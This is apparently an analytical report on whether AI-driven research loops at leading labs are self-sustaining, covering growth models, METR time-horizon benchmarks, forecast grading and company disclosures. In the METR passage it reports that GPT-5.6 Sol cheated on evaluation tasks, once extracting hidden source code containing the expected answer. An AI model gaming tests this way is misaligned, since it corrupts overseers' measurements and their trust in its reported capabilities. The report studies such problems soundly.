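Most of the earlier estimates ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop was already strong enough in 2026 to sustain an acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1. **Total returns to research.** They estimate that efficiency and research input both grow about 3x a year, which gives 1.
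2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** On Epoch AI's capability index, a doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much research effort rises with each extra point.

With total returns of 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

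The paper has almost no evidence for the third quantity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Staff at Anthropic later reported working about four times as productively with a newer model. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

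A different estimate of the first quantity, yearly growth in efficiency, can reverse that conclusion. The table uses the growth rates from the disputes above and keeps the paper's other figures.

| Efficiency growth per year | Total returns | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x | 1 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50x | 3.6 | 4% |

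The estimated 9% would be just enough at about 7x a year, so it would be more than enough at 10x. But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure behind it is very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would give about 2% to 4% per point.

Uplift in people's own work also overstates the effect on overall research, because experiments still need compute. If labour has a weight of one third, even a fourfold uplift raises research effort by only about 3% per point. Given the paper's other figures, the loop would then fall short by a factor of about five, or by a factor of more than two if efficiency grew 10x a year.

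These figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did. The average could therefore stay below the threshold for some time after the current value has crossed it.

METR's tests provide some evidence of AI agents' weakness that does not depend on surveys. METR gave agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly. This is one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

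### A threshold without measurements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop like a chain reaction. He calculates whether a small improvement in one generation of AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next:

R = χ · a / h

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. The last term, h, is how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev writes it as σ, but it is not the elasticity of substitution. Small gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

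The formula does not include the overall pace of research, so a company that hires more people or buys more chips may progress faster without changing R. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop sustains itself. R can also exceed 1 for some time before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of a development cycle limits the speed too, because a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research a company does.

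Burtsev simulated the loop on a capability scale from 0, today's AI, to 1, the limit of current methods. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He set the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with the median in a survey of experts. The runs below differ only in a. The starting values of R follow from his other settings.

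| Feedback strength a | R in 2026 | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The two fastest runs thus assume that the loop already sustains itself in 2026. Burtsev says that the runs are not forecasts and that no direct estimates exist for *a*, for the rate at which χ rises or for the growing difficulty of research. He describes Cunningham and colleagues' condition as closely related to his own. Their product of 0.56 would fall between the runs with *a* = 0.5 and *a* = 3, though it depends on the guesses described above.

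In the model, the loop could also sustain itself across an industry even when R is below 1 at every company. If improvements spread quickly, each company's research makes the others more productive, and some of the benefit returns to it. In one example with several competing blocs, R is below 1 for each bloc alone but about 1.15 for all of them together. An auditor who saw only one company's records could miss this.

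### The inputs that everyone had to guess

None of these studies had a count of researchers at the leading companies, so they used the number of people who publish papers, the number of computing graduates or total headcounts instead. They also had no yearly series for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu derived one from training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assumed that experiment compute grows roughly as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. That assumption would not hold for a company that was shifting chips between research and serving customers.

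The historical estimates leave out research done by AI. Whitfill and Wu assume there was none before 2025, though they consider that assumption borderline for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the compute for AI researchers, so their estimate of the returns may be too high. Their 3x efficiency rate also comes from a study published in 2024, before the growth in AI research that they want to assess.

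All of these authors also had to assume how progress would respond if labour grew enormously while compute stayed fixed, because no company has yet been in that position. Forethought later modelled how fast and how far such a loop could go. To account for the uncertainty, it ran the model many times, drawing each parameter from a wide range, uniformly on a log scale. The spread of the results reflects the ranges Forethought chose.

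## Can a takeoff forecast be tested before the takeoff?

Outsiders who cannot measure r could instead judge forecasters by their record on AI progress. Someone who has been right so far is probably worth listening to about what comes next, but nobody has a record on the period after AI has taken over research, which is what takeoff forecasts mostly concern.

### Why the forecasts are hard to score

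Many of these forecasts are conditional. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the pace of progress will triple within two years of AI matching the best human researchers. If AI has not matched them by 2030, or a government halts the largest training runs before it does, the forecast will still be untested.

The forecasts also concern work that companies do in private, often with unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump in early 2026, but that its unreleased models point to a lasting, faster trend.

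Even with full access to the data, it would be hard to tell rival forecasts apart early on, because they predict similar early growth. In the earlier example, where the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, steady growth completes three doublings in 36 months. If r is 1.2, the three doublings take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, or about 32 in total. By month 32, efficiency has risen 8-fold on the accelerating path and 6.4-fold on the steady one. Published estimates of efficiency growth over a single year differ by far more than that.

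In practice the gap would be even smaller, because nobody knows exactly how long the first doubling took. Steady growth with a doubling every 10.7 months also completes three doublings in 32 months, and the two paths never differ by more than about 9% in that time. After five years, however, efficiency has risen about 110-fold on the accelerating path and 48-fold on this steady one. So someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects steady growth could both cite the first three years as support.

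### Fitting straight and curved lines

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to find out whether the line has already started to bend. It uses four measures of capability:

- Epoch AI's capability index
- METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that a model can complete, on a log scale
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and has no outside tools

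The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers compared the curves on data they had held back. They fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error on later ones, then added one more model and repeated. They decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months. They also removed single data points, or short stretches of data, to see whether the ranking changed.

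On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward. A pair of straight lines fit best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single straight line fit best.

The test can reject the view that nothing has changed since 2023, but it can't distinguish a one-off change from the start of runaway acceleration. Two straight lines describe a shift to a faster but steady pace, which a better training method could produce without any feedback loop. Several curves that keep accelerating fit individual measures nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot pin down a growth rate.

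The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models intensively. WeirdML might show no change because companies have not trained for its unusual format, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Companies were adding chips throughout the years the data cover, so even if the hyperbola had fit clearly better, that would not have shown that software alone was responsible.

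### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR's time horizon is the measure that takeoff forecasters use most. METR times people on coding tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds 50% of the time. The 80% horizon, at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter.

Very different models can be compared on this scale. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole series, and faster in recent years. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that revision, put the recent pace at tenfold a year. It attributed this to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement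 learning, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could have been a statistical artefact.

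Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs to do one.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a second problem. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

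| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the reliable range |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest value would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest would have made it a huge leap. METR considered none of the three values robust, but it still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That judgment may well be right, but it can't be used to test the trend because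 it relies partly on it.

METR extended the suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, which include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is still about a tenfold increase a year, so the slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* was not yet visible, though it could still come by the end of 2027, as forecast.

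Models did worse on the judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study is the last part of research that AI learns, the time horizon could keep doubling for some time before AI can carry out AI research on its own.

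In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's benchmark with work inside the companies. He calculates from figures published by OpenAI and Google that their models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. METR expected some gap because its task times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast.

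A 33-fold gap in level does not refute a forecast of growth. It amounts to about five doublings, or a delay of less than two years at recent rates. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continues, it would count heavily against the forecasts. But the tasks in a company's workload change over time. Researchers who trust a model more will probably give it vaguer and harder tasks, so its success rate at a given task length could stay flat while it improves.

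### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It included enough dated figures to be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also from AI Futures Project, compares each prediction with how fast things actually moved. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

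| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| AI's uplift to software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind, on the authors' own estimate |

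The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gives 65%, averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI progress. Later in 2026 they raised the grade to roughly 70–90%, partly because they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the scenario had done badly.

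In August 2025 an online commenter, tdko, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve published with the scenario reached four hours by the end of the year. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve. The forecasters later found that they had drawn that curve wrongly. Compared with a typical run of their model at the scenario's speed, progress was almost exactly on schedule. The commenter was right to check the published curve against the data, but the check refuted only that curve, not the model.

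Uplift matters most for the feedback loop, and its grade is the weakest. Nobody had measured uplift inside a leading company, so the authors compared their old guess with a newer one. Between the two guesses, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and the authors lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about what they had first assumed for the start. In a comment, the AI Futures Project said this arguably makes the grade too harsh. The grade could equally be too generous, since the newer estimate is also a guess.

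None of this tests the takeoff itself. In the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence happens in 2027, and even at the end of 2026 AI makes software research only 1.9 times as fast. A good score for 2025 shows that the authors understood benchmarks, revenue and chip purchases, but someone who thought r was 0.5 could have made the same predictions for that year.

The forecasters use the grade to revise the scenario's dates. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 once they allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. This calculation slows the scenario's timeline but does not change its ending. They did not expect the 2026 data to make them highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

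### Asking panels of forecasters

Panels can at least record what people expect before the results are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments).

In one question, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was most of the growth that the panel had expected over eight months.

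The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecaster in both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Scoring these dates may take decades and will depend on the panel's own opinion. The institute has already had to revise its report on an earlier question because of how it had framed forecasts of panellists' later opinions. The near miss on time horizons suggests that the panel underestimates short-term progress, but it is weak evidence about the speed of a takeoff, which neither question covers.

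METR (2025) came closer with a pilot study, run with the same institute, that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether the pace of progress would triple before 2029. The study measured progress by "effective compute", which is how much more computing a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. A model with twice the training compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The pace would count as tripled if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

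The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Most of the disagreement had therefore been about whether AI would reach that level, rather than what would follow. Supposing that AI had succeeded at day-long research tasks hardly changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

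The study's most useful result is an observation that would bring the views of two disagreeing groups together. Its numerical estimates are less reliable, because there were only 18 participants, they disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and some seem to have understood the definitions differently. Effective compute also combines hardware with software, so a boom in chip purchases could satisfy the definition. The participants thought that unlikely, and expected any surge to come mainly from techniques applied after the main training run.

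### Can anything count against a takeoff forecast?

A critic could say that no result will refute these forecasts. If progress is slower than a scenario predicted, forecasters can postpone the takeoff. If AI has not yet automated research, they can say the forecast does not yet apply, because it is conditional on that automation. The AI Futures Project describes its method as writing a detailed scenario, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track, and then adjusting the forecast to be faster or slower. If the method is used this way, a disappointing year changes the predicted date of the takeoff but not its predicted speed or likelihood. The group now also states its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a takeoff delayed by a pause would not count against the forecast.

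The charge is fair when a forecaster offers only a date. But an expectation of runaway progress depends on claims about how AI research works now, and each of those can fail early. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three steps:

1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour produces more research in total, even though the chips for experiments are limited.
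3. More research produces better AI.

Uplift is evidence about the first step, and diminishing returns are evidence about the third. Bottlenecks would appear in the second. Davidson applied this scheme to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. He thinks a twofold speedup from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always considered more plausible.

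Under the CES ceilings described earlier, a twofold speedup from labour alone would rule out a σ of 0.5 or lower but would be consistent with 0.71. It is hard to show that a speedup came from labour alone. Davidson argues that once people accept that progress has sped up, they must find at least one of the three steps more plausible. That follows only if the company was not also adding chips and money faster than before. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

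Some forecasters change their minds on this kind of evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who went back to expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 after METR's assessment. Revisions like his would be more persuasive if forecasters had written down beforehand which results would change their forecasts, and in which direction.

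Todd attempted roughly this kind of test in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude Mythos Preview had scored well above the trend on Anthropic's own capability index, and Todd listed four possible reasons: a fluke or a company catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills that make long tasks suddenly easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He thought the first two most plausible. He then listed what to watch over the next three months, including revenue, the price of computing and whether the next big models were also above trend. The most specific indicator was the model's 80% time horizon, which would be around six hours if the jump on Anthropic's index carried over to METR's tasks. METR measured about three hours, which counts against the most dramatic reading of the jump. METR's shortage of long tasks does not explain the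 low figure well, because its longest tasks take much more than three hours.

Surveys can collect such predictions from many people. One survey, which Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project helped to analyse, asked people at the start of 2025 how AI would progress that year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by December, but it reached only 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. In the 2026 edition, the AI Futures Project also asked for forecasts of uplift, which is closer to what the loop depends on than benchmark scores or revenue.

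Sceptics should make testable predictions too, because forecasts of a bottleneck are as hard to refute as forecasts of a takeoff if the date can always be pushed back. They could predict how much labour it will take before scarce compute begins to limit progress. In the CES example with equal weights, thirty times the labour on the same chips makes progress 5.5 times as fast if σ is 1 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0.71. A company might have that much effective labour while people still did a small part of the research, so both sides could state their predictions now and test them before the research was fully automated.

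## What do AI companies publish about their own acceleration?

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to release much more, and Google followed on a smaller scale. Most of the new figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours that AI agents ran, and few measure progress.

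### Anthropic's code share and research tests

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and can be attributed to Claude by its tracking system. It considers the figure conservative because the system misses some of Claude's work and automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

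The share of code written by AI counts lines regardless of their value. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week and has an AI add 4,000 lines of rarely used tools, the AI's share is 80%, but the team has gained very little. For this reason, the guess in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

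Some of the extra code does useful work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to those errors for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

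Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results show real improvement between models, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and is not evidence about real training runs. In METR's NanoGPT test, agents also found easy improvements quickly and then made little further progress.

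Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in past work sessions where a person had taken an unproductive detour. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview. It preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time on 127 other moments where the person had chosen well. Claude may therefore be useful as a second opinion on a doubtful decision, but the test doesn't show that it has better judgement than the researchers.

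### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Its scale, developed by Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

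Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The records could also bias the result, because a researcher may spend a week deciding what to study next and leave only one message about it.

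Even with perfect ratings, the same index value would be consistent with very different amounts of uplift, because the index describes the work the company does now, and cheap AI labour changes what work a company does. The table gives three invented cases in which Claude leads 26% of the work. The last column assumes that labour has a weight of one third in research, λ is 1 and compute stays the same.

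| What changed | Uplift | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| People work as before, and Claude adds 35% more work of negligible value | none | 1x |
| Claude takes over 26% of the old work, and the rest takes people as long as before | 1.35x | 1.1x |
| Claude takes over 26%, and people do another 64% twice as fast with its help | 2.4x | 1.3x |

In the last case, software progress is only a third faster even though AI takes part in 90% of the work. Overall progress is soon limited by the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

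The index came with some figures on resources. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research and development. To calculate the 12%, Anthropic must have measured the total compute used for AI-driven research, but readers can't work out that total from the percentage. The total is similar to the quantity for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

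### OpenAI's records of agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as hours spent solving the problem. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot too.

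Success rates are more informative. An AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an unclear outcome. In the six months before the September post, a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

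A November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

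OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas. These are recollections from a small number of staff, but they concern who comes up with research ideas, which counts of code don't measure.

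Capability has grown much more steadily than the use of agents. Agents worked eleven times as much per researcher in October as in May. OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of all companies have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different models and periods. The work of October's agents will mostly show up in later models, so a larger effect could still come.

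OpenAI's most unusual disclosure concerns pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text. On OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. The improvement accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

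This is a rare case of a company estimating what caused an acceleration, though it gives no numbers for the causes. The measure covers only pretraining. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later training stages and reasoning. He also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

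### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The typical respondent therefore regards 60 people with agents as roughly equal to 100 people without them, an uplift of about 1.7.

The answers also give a rough value for labour's weight in research. If research input is L^a · C^(1−a), losing 40% of the people does as much damage as losing 30% of the compute when

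0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a)

This gives an a of about 0.41. Cunningham and colleagues estimate total returns of 1, which would make r about 0.41 as well, and the loop would fade. It would accelerate only if total returns were above 2.4.

These answers are weak evidence because the trade was hypothetical. Respondents may also have differed on whether a team's compute includes the chips that run its agents. And, like the studies of σ in other industries, answers about cuts of 30% or 40% provide little information about a company with a thousand times the labour.

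### Why these figures don't give r

OpenAI publishes data related to several of the figures needed to calculate r, but none of the figures themselves. It reports each model's log-perplexity but not its training compute, which readers would need to calculate an efficiency trend and to tell how much of the 2026 acceleration came from larger training runs.

OpenAI has also published only some of the data needed to calculate how much of its research budget goes to agents. At its list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. That is about $600,000 and $5.75 million over 250 working days. Cunningham and colleagues' method requires agent spending as a share of the whole research budget, which OpenAI has not published. Running its own models also costs OpenAI less than the list price, and the average is probably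 far above the median because the heaviest users spend so much more than everyone else.

The September post does give relative figures for how OpenAI divides its compute. In the week after the company restricted work with Astra on 7 August for security reasons, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Those assigned to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI evidently keeps detailed records of its research compute, since it can report such shifts week by week.

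### Google's figures and the gap to the benchmarks

Google was early to publish the share of its new code that AI writes. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That figure is now two years old and has the same weakness as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind released a chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model showing how often AI succeeds at staff tasks of different lengths, but the chart covers only one period.

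Naam's comparison of real research tasks with METR's benchmark relies on Google's chart and on OpenAI's task data. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for broken tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate, based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index.

His claim that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown slowly depends on measuring it at 80% success. In October, agents succeeded more often at tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March at tasks half as long. If the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles, OpenAI's percentages imply that the length at which agents succeed 35% of the time rose from about 1.6 hours in March to 5.7 hours in October. That length doubled about every four months, close to the trend on METR's benchmark.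 Extrapolated to 80% success under the same assumption, the length barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October.

Extrapolating to an 80% success rate goes far beyond the range of the two groups of tasks, so the exact minutes are unreliable. But the pattern suggests that agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones. Some of those failures may be unrelated to length. If a sixth of all requests are too vague to fulfil, even an agent that completes 95% of the rest succeeds only 79% of the time.

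Whether 80% is the right success rate to use depends on how companies use the agents. If a person checks the results and can easily spot failures, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time can save a lot of work. An unsupervised agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row only 11% of the time. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against research soon running without people than against large productivity gains for people who supervise agents.

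### How well do people judge their own speed?

Several of the companies' figures depend on what staff believe about their own work. METR tested such beliefs in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer.

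The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which are far more capable. The error in the developers' beliefs, about 40 percentage points on average by METR's estimate, is still relevant because companies continue to rely on such beliefs. Another METR trial in late 2025 pointed towards a speedup, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out no effect. METR expects such trials to become more expensive because doing a task without AI now takes much more effort.

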